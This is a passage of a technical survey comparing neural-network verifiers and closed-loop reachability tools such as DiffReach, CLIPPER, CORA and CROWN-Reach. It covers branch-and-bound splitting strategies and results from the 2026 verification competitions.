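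Without splitting, Reach-LP is loose. Its area error of 1,590 corresponds to a box about 40 times too wide in each direction, if the error is spread evenly. Reach-SDP has a smaller error but uses semidefinite programming, a slower kind of convex optimisation. Reach-LP is fast enough to leave time for splitting. With 16 parts, its error is a sixth of unsplit Reach-SDP's, and it takes about 1/160 of the time. Splitting Reach-SDP as well gives the tightest result, but takes 11 minutes.

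This remedy depends on having few uncertain variables. Halving the range of every variable produces 4 boxes for the double integrator and over 4,000 for a system with 12 variables. The bounds themselves scale much better, and Everett and colleagues applied their method to a system with 270 state variables.

### Curved plants: immrax and CROWN-Reach

immrax uses CROWN inside a mixed-monotone embedding, which follows the lower and upper corners of a box through time. Jafarpour and colleagues developed this interval method for continuous-time plants, where the motion of a box's lower end depends only on the states at that end, since a run has to cross the boundary to leave the box. Suppose that x′ = u with the controller from the running example. If the analysis keeps only the range of u, the control input at x = −r could be −0.5r, so the box grows. CROWN's lower line, evaluated at x = −r, shows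 instead that u is at least 0.5αr, so the box shrinks for any positive α.

This helps only partly when there are several state variables. The tool can fix one variable at an endpoint of its interval, but the others still range over their whole intervals, and the box doesn't capture how they vary with the control input. immrax's newer polytope method uses equal-slope bounds and keeps more of the relation between the state variables and the control input.

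CROWN-Reach runs CROWN or α-CROWN over a box of states and inserts the resulting linear bounds into its Taylor models. Sasaki and colleagues describe this combination as symbolic. Shen and Chou (2026) write in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* that CROWN-Reach and POLAR typically connect the network and plant through intervals alone. For CROWN-Reach, the two descriptions are compatible if Shen and Chou mean the intervals that the verifier takes as input. The details are hard to check because the developers had not yet published a paper on the algorithm when the 2026 competition report appeared.

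An input box can make the network look less stable than it is. Suppose the reachable states satisfy θ = 1 + 0.1s and ω = −0.2s, with s between −1 and 1. A neuron with input 2θ + ω − 2 then always receives zero. Over the box around these states, θ runs from 0.9 to 1.1 and ω from −0.2 to 0.2, so the computed input runs from −0.4 to 0.4 and CROWN has to relax the neuron.

Shen and Chou's tool, DiffReach, avoids this by changing the network's inputs. It writes the state as c + As + e, where s contains the Taylor model's symbols and e lies in the model's error interval. It then runs CROWN on the network N(c + As + e), with s and e as inputs. The range of s and e is a box, as CROWN requires, and the first layer's weights now include the relation between θ and ω. In the example, the coefficients of s cancel before any relaxation.

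### Why DiffReach needs one shared slope

DiffReach also needs the controller's output as a Taylor model to continue the plant analysis from it. In one dimension, a linear Taylor model is a strip between two parallel lines, but CROWN's two lines normally have different slopes. DiffReach therefore requires both bounds to use the same slope. This slope becomes the linear part of the Taylor model, and the gap between the intercepts goes into the error interval.

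A tool could instead compute CROWN's usual lines and convert them afterwards, but this can leave a wider interval. For a ReLU with input z between −1 and 3, CROWN's lower line is z and its upper line is 0.75z + 0.75. The gap between them shrinks from 1 at z = −1 to 0 at z = 3, so the line halfway between them needs an error interval of width 1 to cover both. If both lines have slope 0.75 from the start, the interval is 0.75 wide.

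The strip is still looser than the wedge. Its area in this example is 3, compared with the wedge's 2, and for a neuron that is almost stable the strip has nearly twice the area. Zhang and colleagues measured the effect on whole networks by comparing CROWN with an older method, Fast-Lin, which is the special case of CROWN where every ReLU has two parallel lines. Letting the slopes differ improved the certified bounds by up to 26%. They tested single evaluations of classifiers, so their results do not show how the looseness builds up over many control steps.

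In the running example, requiring parallel lines at every neuron fixes α at 0.5, which widens the bound on the next state from ±0.5r to ±0.75r. But the Taylor model only requires the final bounds on u to be parallel. Because the two neurons mirror each other, those bounds share the slope −(0.25 + 0.5α) for every α. A tool that applied the constraint only to the final bounds could therefore choose α = 1 and get the exact range. Controllers without this symmetry would usually lose some precision whether the constraint applied at every neuron or only to the final bounds.

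DiffReach loses some of the dependence on earlier errors too. After CROWN bounds the network in terms of s and e, DiffReach replaces the terms in e with their range, so the plant analysis can no longer cancel an earlier error in the state against the controller's response to it.

### What DiffReach gains in speed

DiffReach stores every set in fixed-size arrays so that it can run many analyses at once on a graphics processor. It allows only linear terms and products of a symbol with time, so storage grows with the square of the number of state variables. With a full set of quadratic terms, storage would grow with the cube.

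Shen and Chou first compared DiffReach with CROWN on a discrete-time system whose dynamics are a neural network with three hidden layers of 96 neurons and random weights. Over ten steps and 128 initial sets, DiffReach was about 100 times faster. CROWN's sets were slightly tighter because it bounded all the steps jointly, whereas DiffReach bounded them one at a time. The two methods also constrain slopes differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of either difference.

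They also compared DiffReach with immrax on the equations of a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. immrax was slightly faster, but its sets were much larger, and in up to 95% of cases numerical overflow made them infinite. Dividing each initial set into 64 parts did not solve the problem. This test mainly shows the weakness of interval propagation through a plant with 12 state variables, and provides little evidence about immrax's polytope method.

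Linear bounds are fast enough to compute that there is time to refine them. In one test, splitting the input set into eight parts reduced the computed volume from 91.9 to 27.6 and increased the time from 2.1 to 4.8 milliseconds. Twenty steps of gradient-based refinement reduced the volume further, to 18.2, but took 108 milliseconds.

Two larger systems show how much the result depends on the plant. For six quadrotors coupled by spring-like forces, with 72 state variables, DiffReach analysed 100 steps in 0.20 seconds, compared with 0.14 seconds for a single quadrotor. Its position ranges were on average 1.37 times as wide as those from 100,000 simulated runs. A planar robot arm with ten joints has only 40 state variables but gave looser results:

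| Method | Horizontal range of the arm's tip | Vertical range | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 simulated runs | 0.48 | 0.63 | 1.09 s |
| DiffReach, no splitting | 0.84 | 1.23 | 0.05 s |
| DiffReach, 64 parts | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.12 s |
| DiffReach, 512 parts | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.39 s |

The simulated ranges are too small if the samples miss extreme states, so these comparisons may overstate DiffReach's error. Even so, using 512 parts removed only about 30% of the excess width horizontally and just over half vertically.

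Long horizons remain difficult in continuous time. For a quadrotor with a neural network controller, the median computed volume was 1.9 times the sampled volume at the standard horizon and 18.6 times at five times that length. These figures exclude the 42% of runs in which the computed set became infinite. Splitting the ranges of the three orientation angles into eight parts in total reduced the ratio at the longest horizon to 6.2 and the share of failed runs to 24%.

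## When bounds are too loose, what should be split?

Linear bounds that fail over a large set often succeed on its halves, because a straight line fits a curve or a ReLU better over a shorter range. Branch and bound applies this idea repeatedly, using a list of subproblems that at first holds only the whole problem. The verifier takes a subproblem from the list and computes its bounds. If the bounds prove the property, the verifier drops that subproblem. If it finds a real violation, it reports the violation and stops. Otherwise it splits the subproblem and adds the parts to the list. The property is proved when the list is empty, because the parts together cover the whole original problem.

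Splitting multiplies the work, so tools first try steps that need less computation. In the pipeline that Li and colleagues describe for control problems, α,β-CROWN first searches for a violation by taking gradient steps from many starting points. It then computes bounds once over the whole set, and starts splitting only if neither step settles the question. It also searches for violations inside the smaller parts, where they may be easier to find. If time runs out, the result is unknown.

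A closed-loop tool can split the initial set, the sign of a neuron's input, or the state at an intermediate step.

### Splitting the initial set

In the running example, x lies between −r and r, the next state is x + u, and the controller is u = −0.5·ReLU(x) + 0.5·ReLU(−x). If the tool splits the range of x at zero, one neuron is on and the other is off in each half, so CROWN doesn't need to relax either one. It returns u = −0.5x for both halves, which gives the exact range of ±0.5r for the next state. Without the split, CROWN reaches this range only if the tool happens to choose the slope α = 1.

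The same cut helps much less with a tool that passes on only a box. If a cell runs from a to a + w, with a at least 0, the control input lies between −0.5(a + w) and −0.5a, so the computed next state can be as high as a + w − 0.5a = 0.5a + w. For the outermost cell, a = r − w, so the bound is 0.5r + 0.5w. A better network verifier cannot remove the extra 0.5w, because the output range is already exact. To show that the next state stays within 0.6r, the tool needs cells no wider than 0.2r, which means ten of them.

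With several state variables, the number of cells multiplies:

| Cells per variable | Bound on the next state | Cells for 4 variables | Cells for 12 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5r | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | r | 16 | 4,096 |
| 10 | 0.6r | 10,000 | 10¹² |
| 100 | 0.51r | 10⁸ | 10²⁴ |

A graphics processor can bound 10,000 cells in one batch, which is enough to split each of four variables into ten intervals. If a batch takes 10 milliseconds, splitting 12 variables the same way would take more than 11 days for a single control step.

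In real problems, splitting the initial set can take fewer cells than the number of state variables suggests. The competition's quadrotor has 12 state variables, but six of them start at exactly zero, so splitting each of the others into ten gives a million cells. This reduction applies only to the initial set, because after a few steps all the variables that the dynamics couple to the uncertain ones vary as well.

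Branch and bound also avoids a uniform grid, because it splits only the cells that need it and only along one variable at a time. The simplest rule halves the longest side of the box. Li and colleagues usually prefer a rule that also uses the computed bound. It scores each variable |a|·w, where a is the variable's coefficient in the bound and w is the width of its range, and splits the variable with the highest score. The pendulum's initial box is 0.175 wide in θ and 0.2 wide in ω, so the first rule halves ω. If the bound contains the terms 3θ + 0.5ω, the scores are 0.525 for θ and 0.1 for ω, so the second rule halves θ.

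The second rule does not always do better. A coefficient measures how much the bound varies with a variable, not how loose the bound is. Suppose the true function is exactly 3θ plus a curved function of ω. Halving the range of θ then does not tighten the bound, but the rule halves it three times, creating eight cells, before it splits ω.

### Splitting neurons

A neuron split fixes the sign of one unstable neuron's input, as an exact solver does when it sets a binary variable. Once the tool has fixed the sign for every unstable neuron, a linear program can solve the remaining problem, so the search is complete for ReLU networks. Splitting k unstable neurons produces at most 2^k parts, however many state variables the plant has.

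Splitting a neuron can also divide the input region in a better place than splitting the region into boxes. A neuron with input 2θ − ω − 1 switches along a slanted line in the plane of θ and ω. One neuron split follows that line exactly, but boxes can only approximate it with a staircase.

However, plain linear bounds cannot make full use of a neuron split. Suppose the tool splits the first neuron of the running example and looks at the part where it is off, so x ≤ 0. The next state is then x + 0.5·ReLU(−x). With the old upper line for the second neuron, CROWN gets

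x + u ≤ 0.75x + 0.25r.

Its maximum over the box is r, at x = r, a state that the split excluded. This is twice the bound that CROWN could reach with α = 1 and no split.

β-CROWN brings the excluded half back into the calculation. Since x ≤ 0 in this part, the quantity −βx is never negative for β ≥ 0, so adding it to an upper bound keeps the bound valid:

x + u ≤ (0.75 − β)x + 0.25r.

At β = 0.75, the coefficient of x is zero and the bound drops to 0.25r. If the tool also uses the constraint x ≤ 0 to update the second neuron's limits, it finds that this neuron is always on. The next state is then 0.5x, and β = 0.5 gives the true maximum of 0.

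Each split neuron has its own Lagrange multiplier β, which the tool tunes by gradient steps together with the slopes α. Any non-negative β gives a sound bound, so the tuning can stop at any time. The calculation is still a series of matrix products, which a graphics processor can run for many parts at once. On tests of image classifiers and similar networks, *Beta-CROWN* reports speeds up to three orders of magnitude higher than branch and bound with linear programs, though this comparison is with the tools of 2021.

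The developers of α,β-CROWN have since added Clip-and-Verify, which works with both input and neuron splits. It removes the parts of a subproblem where the bounds already prove the property and tightens the limits on neurons in the rest. The developers report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) that it cut both problem size and running time by more than half when they verified neural Lyapunov functions, which are used to prove stability.

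A tool also needs a way to choose which neuron to split. According to Akinwande and colleagues, α,β-CROWN by default ranks the unstable neurons by a quick estimate of how much each split would improve the bound. It then computes actual bounds for the top few candidates and splits the best one.

### Sigmoid, tanh and other curved operations

GenBaB, another part of α,β-CROWN, extends this kind of splitting to curved operations. It cuts the range of the operation's input and draws new bounding lines for each part. Between −3 and 3, CROWN's two lines for tanh are 0.65 apart. A cut at zero reduces the average gap to 0.41. Two cuts, at −1 and 1, reduce it to 0.09, because the curve is nearly straight in the middle and nearly flat on both sides.

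For a tanh network, the search can end once the bounds are tight enough to prove the property. It may run forever if the property holds with no margin, because no finite number of splits makes the network affine.

Quick estimates designed for ReLUs do not work for these operations, so GenBaB uses linear bounds directly from the candidate operation to the network's inputs. With these bounds, it can estimate the improvement from splitting each candidate without a full pass through the network each time.

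### What the network competition measures

VNN-COMP compares network verifiers on rented computers of equal cost. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list 13 tools. The first six were:

| Place in 2026 | Tool | Place in 2025 | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 1 | linear bounds with input splits, neuron splits and GenBaB |
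| 2 | vibecheck | did not enter | linear bounds, zonotopes, star sets and mixed-integer programs, with its own branch and bound |
| 3 | PyRAT | 3 | zonotopes, with input splits on small problems and neuron splits on larger ReLU networks |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 2 | an SMT-style search that learns from failed branches |
| 5 | NNV | 5 | star sets, first approximate and then exact |
| 6 | CORA | 4 | zonotopes, with input and neuron splits together |

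A tool gets 10 points for a correct answer, none for "unknown" or a timeout, and loses 150 for a wrong answer. The two lowest-placed tools have faults that can cause wrong answers, according to their developers' own entries. Agate, in last place, returned invalid counterexamples because of a late programming error. SobolBox, in 12th, estimates a network's output range from samples and a numerical search. This range can be too small, so its developer calls the tool's proofs "high-confidence but unsound".

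SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry that runs CROWN and α-CROWN without any splitting, came ninth. Entering every benchmark probably helped, because the total score adds up all of them, but the result still suggests that many of the problems do not need branch and bound. Branch and bound also fails to solve some problems in the time allowed. On one set of image classifiers, α,β-CROWN left 2,994 of 60,000 unsolved after 1,000 seconds each.

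Most of VNN-COMP's 30 benchmarks test a single evaluation of a network outside the control loop, often an image classifier. The largest network has 138 million parameters. Two benchmarks, cersyve and LSNC-ReLU, build a plant's dynamics into the network. They check whether a condition holds at every state in a region, which is easier to express as a single query than the loop's behavior over 50 steps.

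A high competition ranking shows that a tool splits well when the error comes from a neural network, but in a closed loop, much of the error may come from the plant.

### Splitting the state between steps

CLIPPER, which Akinwande and colleagues published in September 2026, applies branch and bound to the controller and the plant together. For the pendulum, its graph unrolls 20 steps and contains 20 copies of the controller and 20 BART relaxations of the sine. If the plant has disturbances, the graph gets an extra set of inputs at every step.

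CLIPPER can split a neuron, as α,β-CROWN does, or a state variable at any step. Splitting a state variable at step 0 is an ordinary split of the initial set. Each subproblem consists of a box for the inputs, any limits CLIPPER has placed on later states, the affine bounds on the dynamics within those limits, and the ranges of any neurons it has split.

Splitting an intermediate variable can take far fewer cells than splitting the initial set. Suppose the sine at step 7 causes most of the looseness because the range of θ(7) is too wide. Splitting θ(7) directly halves that range with two cells. If the plant has two state variables whose initial ranges contribute equally to the width of θ(7), halving one of them narrows θ(7) by only a quarter, so the tool has to halve both, which makes four cells. With 12 variables contributing equally, it needs 4,096 cells.

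The split tightens every enclosure that uses θ(7) and narrows the controller's input range at that step, so it can reduce both the plant's error and the network's error.

Intermediate splits also have drawbacks. An enclosure computed for one cell is valid only for runs that pass through that cell, so CLIPPER must restart from each cell, compute new ranges for the later steps, and bound the rest of the horizon again. Because the cells come from a box around the states at that step, some may contain only states that no run reaches, and CLIPPER has to prove the specification for those as well.

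A smaller problem is that CLIPPER can divide an enclosure only along its grid lines. If a cut falls between two lines, CLIPPER extends the enclosures on both sides to the nearest line, so they overlap. The result is still sound, but some of the work is repeated.

### How CLIPPER chooses a split and moves through time

CLIPPER scores splits of states and neurons on the same scale, using a rule called MUNI (Multi-action Unified Node Improvement). MUNI works backwards through the graph to compute the gradient of the final bound with respect to each node, and uses the size of that gradient to estimate how much a split there would improve the bound. CLIPPER then splits the node with the highest score, normally at the midpoint of its range or the nearest grid line.

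This estimate takes little compute but is rough, because a gradient measures how strongly an error at a node affects the final bound, but not how large that error is. As Akinwande and colleagues describe it, the score also leaves out the width of the node's range, which Li and colleagues include in their input rule. Akinwande and colleagues leave more elaborate rules to future work.

By default, CLIPPER uses concrete steps. For each state variable, it runs one search for the smallest next value and one for the largest, and the results form the box for the next step. This takes 80 searches for 20 steps of the pendulum and 1,200 for 50 steps of a quadrotor.

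If these boxes fail to prove the specification, CLIPPER computes a symbolic set at the step where the check failed. It relaxes the dynamics and the controller over the ranges given by the boxes from the concrete pass, then uses one backward pass to express the state at that step in terms of the initial state and the disturbances. If the result is still too loose, CLIPPER splits a state and checks each cell separately, and every cell has to pass.

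Akinwande and colleagues tested how much the intermediate splits contribute. They ran CLIPPER once with splits allowed at any step and once with splits of the initial set only. They stopped both versions at 96 children, which are the subproblems that splitting creates.

| Problem | Splits allowed | Time | Volume of the final set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle | initial set only | 86.1 s | 7.39 × 10⁻⁶ |
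| Unicycle | any step | 107.9 s | 5.40 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Attitude control | initial set only | 2,272 s | 4.53 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Attitude control | any step | 2,619 s | 2.71 × 10⁻⁷ |

With intermediate splits, the final set's volume was 1.4 times smaller for Unicycle and 1.7 times smaller for attitude control. These systems have four and six state variables, so if the reduction is even across them, each side of the set is only about 8% shorter. The runs also took 25% and 15% longer. That time could have gone to splitting the initial set into more cells instead, so the advantage of intermediate splits is probably smaller at equal running time.

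### How much would a stronger network verifier help?

On the ARCH-COMP problems, MUNI never chose a neuron split. Akinwande and colleagues explain that the controllers are small and most of the error affecting the final bound comes from the plant. In Unicycle's 500-neuron controller, they found only seven unstable neurons in the initial concrete pass.

Even a perfect network verifier could remove only the error from those seven neurons. Their signs allow at most 128 combinations, few enough for a tool to try them all. The enclosures of v cos θ and v sin θ would stay just as loose, and so would the boxes between steps. For a controller like this one, replacing a linear-bound verifier with the winner of VNN-COMP would probably bring little improvement. A tighter plant enclosure or a better way of linking the steps is more likely to help.

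The evidence is weaker for other systems. Akinwande and colleagues did not force CLIPPER to split neurons and compare the results, so the finding depends on MUNI's rough scores. A state split also narrows the controller's input range, so MUNI's scores could be higher for state splits even where the network causes much of the error. The count of seven comes from an initial box at most 0.05 wide in any direction. TORA's controller has 300 neurons, and 53 of them were unstable even with CROWN's ranges.

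Spacecraft docking is a clearer exception. CLIPPER could not prove the specification for a controller with 512 tanh neurons and initial positions spanning 36 units in each direction. The plant is linear, so its dynamics need no relaxation, and the looseness must come from the network, the boxes between steps, or the specification, which sets a speed limit that depends on distance. If the network is the main cause, splitting its neurons with GenBaB might help.

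Controllers that work from camera images may also need stronger network analysis. Akinwande and colleagues tried CLIPPER on an emergency braking system studied earlier by Cai, Fan and Bak. The plant is again linear, and its state is only a distance and a speed. The network is much more complicated because it combines the controller that reads the images with an image generator that stands in for the camera. Cai, Fan and Bak had divided the states into 10,000 cells and used α,β-CROWN on up to three control steps at a time. This left 3,868 cells that they could neither prove safe nor show to be unsafe by simulation.

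CLIPPER settled 1,116 of these, partly with a braking-distance argument that needs no network analysis. Akinwande and colleagues expect CLIPPER will have to split neurons too for the other 2,752. It can already do this, but MUNI did not select a neuron split on this system either.

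## How do the combinations compare, and where do they stop scaling?

Full closed-loop tools were tested on largely the same problems in two comparisons published in 2026. In the ARCH-COMP competition, developers ran their own tools on continuous-time plants. To evaluate CLIPPER, Akinwande and colleagues ran six tools themselves on discrete-time versions of the problems. A tool can succeed in one comparison and fail on the same problem in the other, so the results should not be pooled.

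### The 2026 competition

Sasaki and colleagues report on four tools and 12 benchmarks, several of which have more than one controller. Every tool ran on the same server, which had a 64-core processor and no listed GPU, so CROWN-Reach probably could not use its GPU support. The developers chose the settings for each problem, including how many boxes to divide the initial set into.

| Problem (state variables) | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
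|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control (6) | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Attitude control (6) | 5.2 s | 3.2 s | 7.2 s |
| Unicycle (4) | 8.0 s | 10.5 s | 7.1 s, 21 boxes |
| TORA, ReLU controller (4) | 9.0 s | 2.9 s, 12 boxes | 66 s, 240 boxes |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller (4) | unknown after 5.6 s | 67 s, 225 boxes | 825 s, 72 boxes |
| Navigation, robust controller (4) | 2.3 s | 22 s, 25 boxes | 7.6 s |
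| Navigation, standard controller (4) | 412 s, recursive splitting | 135 s, 640 boxes | not verified |
| Quadrotor (12) | 33 s | 3,466 s, 1,024 boxes | unknown |
| Cart-pole (4) | 227 s, smaller initial set | unknown | no result |
| Spacecraft docking (4) | unknown after 95 s | no result | unknown |

The table omits immrax, which reported six results and assumes that the network acts continuously. It also omits a collision-avoidance benchmark whose networks issue discrete advisories and whose cases each took less than half a second. That leaves 15 problems. CROWN-Reach settled 13 of them by finding a proof or a violation, CORA settled 12, and JuliaReach settled 11.

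No tool is fastest on every problem. CORA proves the quadrotor specification about 100 times faster than CROWN-Reach, but it takes three times as long on the standard navigation controller and returns "unknown" on the double pendulum after 5.6 seconds. CORA's developers used recursive splitting on the navigation problem and let the tool run for almost seven minutes, but they do not mention trying the same on the double pendulum. The "unknown" result therefore shows that one configuration failed, and a longer run might have succeeded.

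A two- or threefold difference in running time is weak evidence about the methods themselves. JuliaReach's developers rewrote their Taylor-model libraries between the 2025 and 2026 competitions, partly because changes to the Julia compiler had slowed the old code. Running time fell from 40 minutes to 14 on the double pendulum and from 232 seconds to 66 on the ReLU version of TORA, while the verdicts stayed essentially the same.

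### Two controllers for the same robot

The navigation benchmark has two controllers that differ only in how they were trained. Both networks have two hidden layers of 64 ReLU neurons and a tanh output, and both must steer the same robot from the same initial set around the same obstacle. The standard network was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, while the robust network's weights were updated using a whole set of possible states around each state.

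CORA took 412 seconds on the standard network and 2.3 seconds on the robust one, making it about 180 times faster. On the robust network, CROWN-Reach needed 25 boxes instead of 640 and ran six times faster. JuliaReach could verify only the robust network. CORA's developers also proposed the set-based training method, which may suit the sets CORA uses and explain part of its larger speedup.

A better network verifier might not do the same for the standard network. If that network reacts sharply to small changes in position, nearby starting points lead to different paths, and the true reachable set is also wide. Tighter bounds remove only the extra width that the verifier adds. The published results do not show how much of the width comes from the verifier and how much from the network's own behavior.

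A controller described as "more robust" can also be unsafe. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all found that the double pendulum's "more robust" controller violates its specification. That specification is stricter than the less robust controller's, requiring the angles and angular velocities to stay between −1.5 and 1.5 rather than between −1.7 and 2.

### Docking starts with almost no slack

Spacecraft docking has only four state variables and a linear plant, yet it remains unsolved. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the nonlinear specification, which limits the spacecraft's speed to

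0.2 + 0.002054 × (distance to the target).

The size of the initial set may matter as much. Both position coordinates start between 70 and 106, so the nearest starting point is 99 units away, where the speed limit is 0.403. Both velocity components may be as large as 0.28, which gives a speed of 0.396. This is less than 2% below the limit, so a small error in the computed speed is enough to make the proof fail.

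JuliaReach proves the specification when the initial velocity ranges are half as wide. The highest starting speed is then 0.198, and the slack at the same corner grows to 0.205.

Loose bounds on the network's output probably contribute too. CORA's developers report that simulated runs look stable while the computed set "explodes over time". Since the plant is linear and CORA does not have to reduce its sets to boxes between steps, the 512 tanh neurons are the most likely source of this growth.

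### The discrete-time comparison

Akinwande and colleagues took 12 problems from nine of the 12 benchmarks in the 2025 competition, which Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025) describe in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*. They left out the double pendulum, cart-pole and collision avoidance benchmarks. They discretized each plant with the forward Euler method and ran the experiments on a workstation with a 16-core processor and a mid-range graphics card.

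Akinwande and colleagues' samples include runs that violate four of the 12 specifications. No tool can prove those four, so for them the tools only have to compute a reachable set. A tool "solves" a problem if it proves the specification or, in these four cases, finishes computing the set. The table gives times in seconds. A cross means the tool failed or was too imprecise, and a dash means it does not support the problem.

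| Problem | Violated in samples? | CLIPPER | CORA | immrax | CROWN-Reach | OvertPoly | OVERTVerify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | no | 0.5 | 60.4 | 10.0 | × | 12.0 | 111 |
| TORA, ReLU | no | 0.7 | 2.0 | 6.1 | × | 562 | 984 |
| TORA, sigmoid | yes | 0.3 | 17.3 | 12.7 | 0.8 | – | – |
| TORA, tanh | yes | 0.1 | 1.4 | 8.1 | 0.7 | – | – |
| Unicycle | no | 79.1 | 13.3 | × | × | 3,941 | 16,348 |
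| Pendulum | yes | 0.2 | 0.7 | 3.8 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Airplane | yes | 14.6 | × | 61.1 | × | – | – |
| Attitude control | no | 3.5 | × | 20.0 | 2.4 | – | – |
| Quadrotor | no | × | × | × | × | – | – |
| Spacecraft docking | no | × | × | × | × | – | – |
| Navigation, standard | no | 865 | 265 | × | × | – | – |
| Navigation, robust | no | 105.5 | 7.4 | × | × | – | – |
| **Solved** | | **10** | **8** | **7** | **4** | **4** | **4** |
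| **Proved** | | **6** | **5** | **3** | **1** | **3** | **3** |

The last row counts only the eight specifications without a known violation. CLIPPER leads CORA there by one problem, attitude control. CORA proves the competition's continuous-time version of that problem in 5.2 seconds.

CORA computed the smallest final set on six problems, CLIPPER on two, and immrax and CROWN-Reach on one each. CLIPPER reports its sets as boxes, so it loses precision to the wrapping effect and has to split more to compensate. Akinwande and colleagues think this is why CORA was faster on the unicycle and navigation problems, where the heading turns as the vehicle moves.

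The times for OvertPoly and OVERTVerify match those in the earlier OvertPoly study to the second, so they may come from the same runs. If so, CLIPPER may have run on different hardware, but that could hardly explain a gap as large as 562 seconds versus 0.7 seconds.

### Why the verdicts differ between the comparisons

Three of the four violated specifications hold in continuous time, where the competition tools prove them. The pendulum shows how the change of model can reverse a verdict. Suppose it starts at the upper corner of its initial set, with θ = 1.175 and ω = 0.2, and the controller produces a constant angular acceleration a. After half a second the true angle is

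1.175 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.125a,

so a = −2.2 brings it to exactly 1 radian, as the specification requires. Forward Euler updates the angle with the velocity from the start of each period, and therefore reacts late to the torque. After ten steps of 0.05 seconds it replaces 0.125a with 0.1125a, and the angle is 1.0275. The continuous-time specification has so little slack that this difference can break it.

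There is more reason for caution about CROWN-Reach's low score. The tool has no discrete-time mode, so Akinwande and colleagues changed its source code to apply the Euler map directly to the Taylor models. They also switched off its search for violations and wrote settings for problems that its developers had not configured. For the other problems, they used settings that the developers had tuned for continuous time.

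The modified tool failed on eight problems, six of which the original proves in the competition: cruise control, the ReLU version of TORA, the unicycle, the quadrotor and both navigation problems. The cruise-control failure is hard to explain by the method itself, because the plant is linear except for a small drag term and the original tool proves its specification in 2.9 seconds. The modification or the settings may be responsible.

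The version of immrax in this comparison also differs from the competition entry. Akinwande and colleagues used its interval method, whereas its developers used their newer polytope method to verify the robust navigation controller in the competition.

Akinwande and colleagues checked their settings against each developer's own scripts. They first ran CORA with one default configuration. Switching to the competition's settings for each problem made CORA's sets smaller but changed no verdicts. On cruise control, they had to use a simpler zonotope than the competition's, which crashed the discrete-time analysis. CORA took 60 seconds on that problem, compared with 3 seconds in the competition, which used different hardware.

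The table is therefore good evidence that CLIPPER handles a wide range of discrete-time problems quickly, but much weaker evidence that the other methods cannot.

### State variables

Akinwande and colleagues attribute CORA's failures on the airplane and attitude control to a representation that needs more computation as the number of state variables and the size of the network grow. The competition results count against that explanation, because CORA proves the specification there for both attitude control, which has six variables, and the quadrotor, which has 12. The competition's airplane also has 12, but it is a weaker test of scaling because a single run from a corner of the initial set is enough to show that the specification is violated.

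The width of the initial set often matters more than the number of variables. In attitude control, all six variables start in intervals 0.01 wide, and the competition table lists no splitting for the three tools. TORA has only four variables, but their intervals are 0.1 wide, and JuliaReach needs to split the initial set into 240 boxes.

The quadrotor has six uncertain variables, each with an interval 0.8 wide. JuliaReach can prove the quadrotor's specification in about ten seconds when each interval is 0.008 wide. Covering the whole initial set with boxes of that size would take 100 per variable, or 10¹² in total, and verifying them one after another would take more than 300,000 years. JuliaReach may be able to handle larger boxes than the one its developers report, but splitting would be practical only with far fewer than 100 pieces per variable.

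CROWN-Reach needed only 1,024 boxes, made by splitting each of the three position coordinates into eight and one of the three velocities into two. In the quadrotor's equations, the rates of change depend on velocities, angles and turning rates, but not on position, which influences the motion only through the controller. Splitting position therefore narrows the network's inputs but leaves the initial enclosure of the plant unchanged, which suggests that much of the looseness comes from bounding the network.

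If the plant caused most of the error, splitting the velocities should have helped more, because the equations multiply them by sines, cosines and turning rates. A tighter network verifier could well reduce the number of boxes for this problem. That would differ from the unicycle, where Akinwande and colleagues found that most of the error comes from the plant. An experiment could test this by keeping CROWN-Reach's plant analysis fixed and counting the boxes needed with CROWN, α-CROWN and a branch-and-bound verifier. The competition report does not include such a test.

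A network verifier cannot help much when the initial set is wide and the plant is strongly nonlinear. The double pendulum's equations multiply squared velocities by sines of angle differences, and dividing by another trigonometric expression makes them even harder to enclose. The pendulum's controller has only two hidden layers, but JuliaReach averaged more than 11 seconds on each of the problem's 72 boxes, compared with about a quarter of a second per box on TORA.

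### Network size

The competition provides little evidence about large networks, and among its small networks, the number of neurons does not predict which problems are hard. The unicycle controller has 500 neurons in one layer, and CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach each take between 7 and 11 seconds on that problem. The standard navigation controller has only 128 hidden neurons, but CORA takes 50 times as long on it as on the unicycle.

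The discrete-time comparison shows the effect of changing the network analysis more clearly, because CLIPPER uses OvertPoly's grid for the plant but not its mixed-integer encoding of the controller. That encoding cannot handle the seven problems with sigmoid or tanh controllers, or the airplane problem. The airplane's ReLU controller has only 220 hidden neurons, fewer than the unicycle's, but the full encoding becomes too large with 12 state variables and six control inputs.

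With linear bounds, CLIPPER accepts all 12 problems and shortens the unicycle proof from over an hour to 79 seconds. Some of this speedup comes from relaxing the plant's enclosure further and using a graphics processor, rather than from how CLIPPER bounds the network.

Controllers that read camera images are a harder test. One is the emergency braking system from *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024), the study by Cai, Fan and Bak that Akinwande and colleagues followed up with CLIPPER. The distance d to the obstacle is at most 60 and the speed v at most 30. The plant is

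d(k+1) = d(k) − 0.05 v(k)

v(k+1) = v(k) − 0.05 a(k),

where the deceleration a depends on the braking command. The car has to stop before d reaches zero.

The image generator takes the distance and four other inputs, which represent variation between images and can change at every control step. The image then goes into a convolutional controller.

As Akinwande and colleagues describe the study, Cai, Fan and Bak first simulated 5,000 runs from each of 10,000 cells and found 3,463 of them unsafe. For the remaining cells, they joined up to three control steps into a single network for α,β-CROWN and rounded the bounds outward to whole cells before continuing. Joining more steps means rounding less often, but each step adds another copy of the image networks and four more inputs.

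| Control steps joined | Cells proved safe |
|---|---|
| One | 0 |
| Two | 384 |
| Three | 2,669 |

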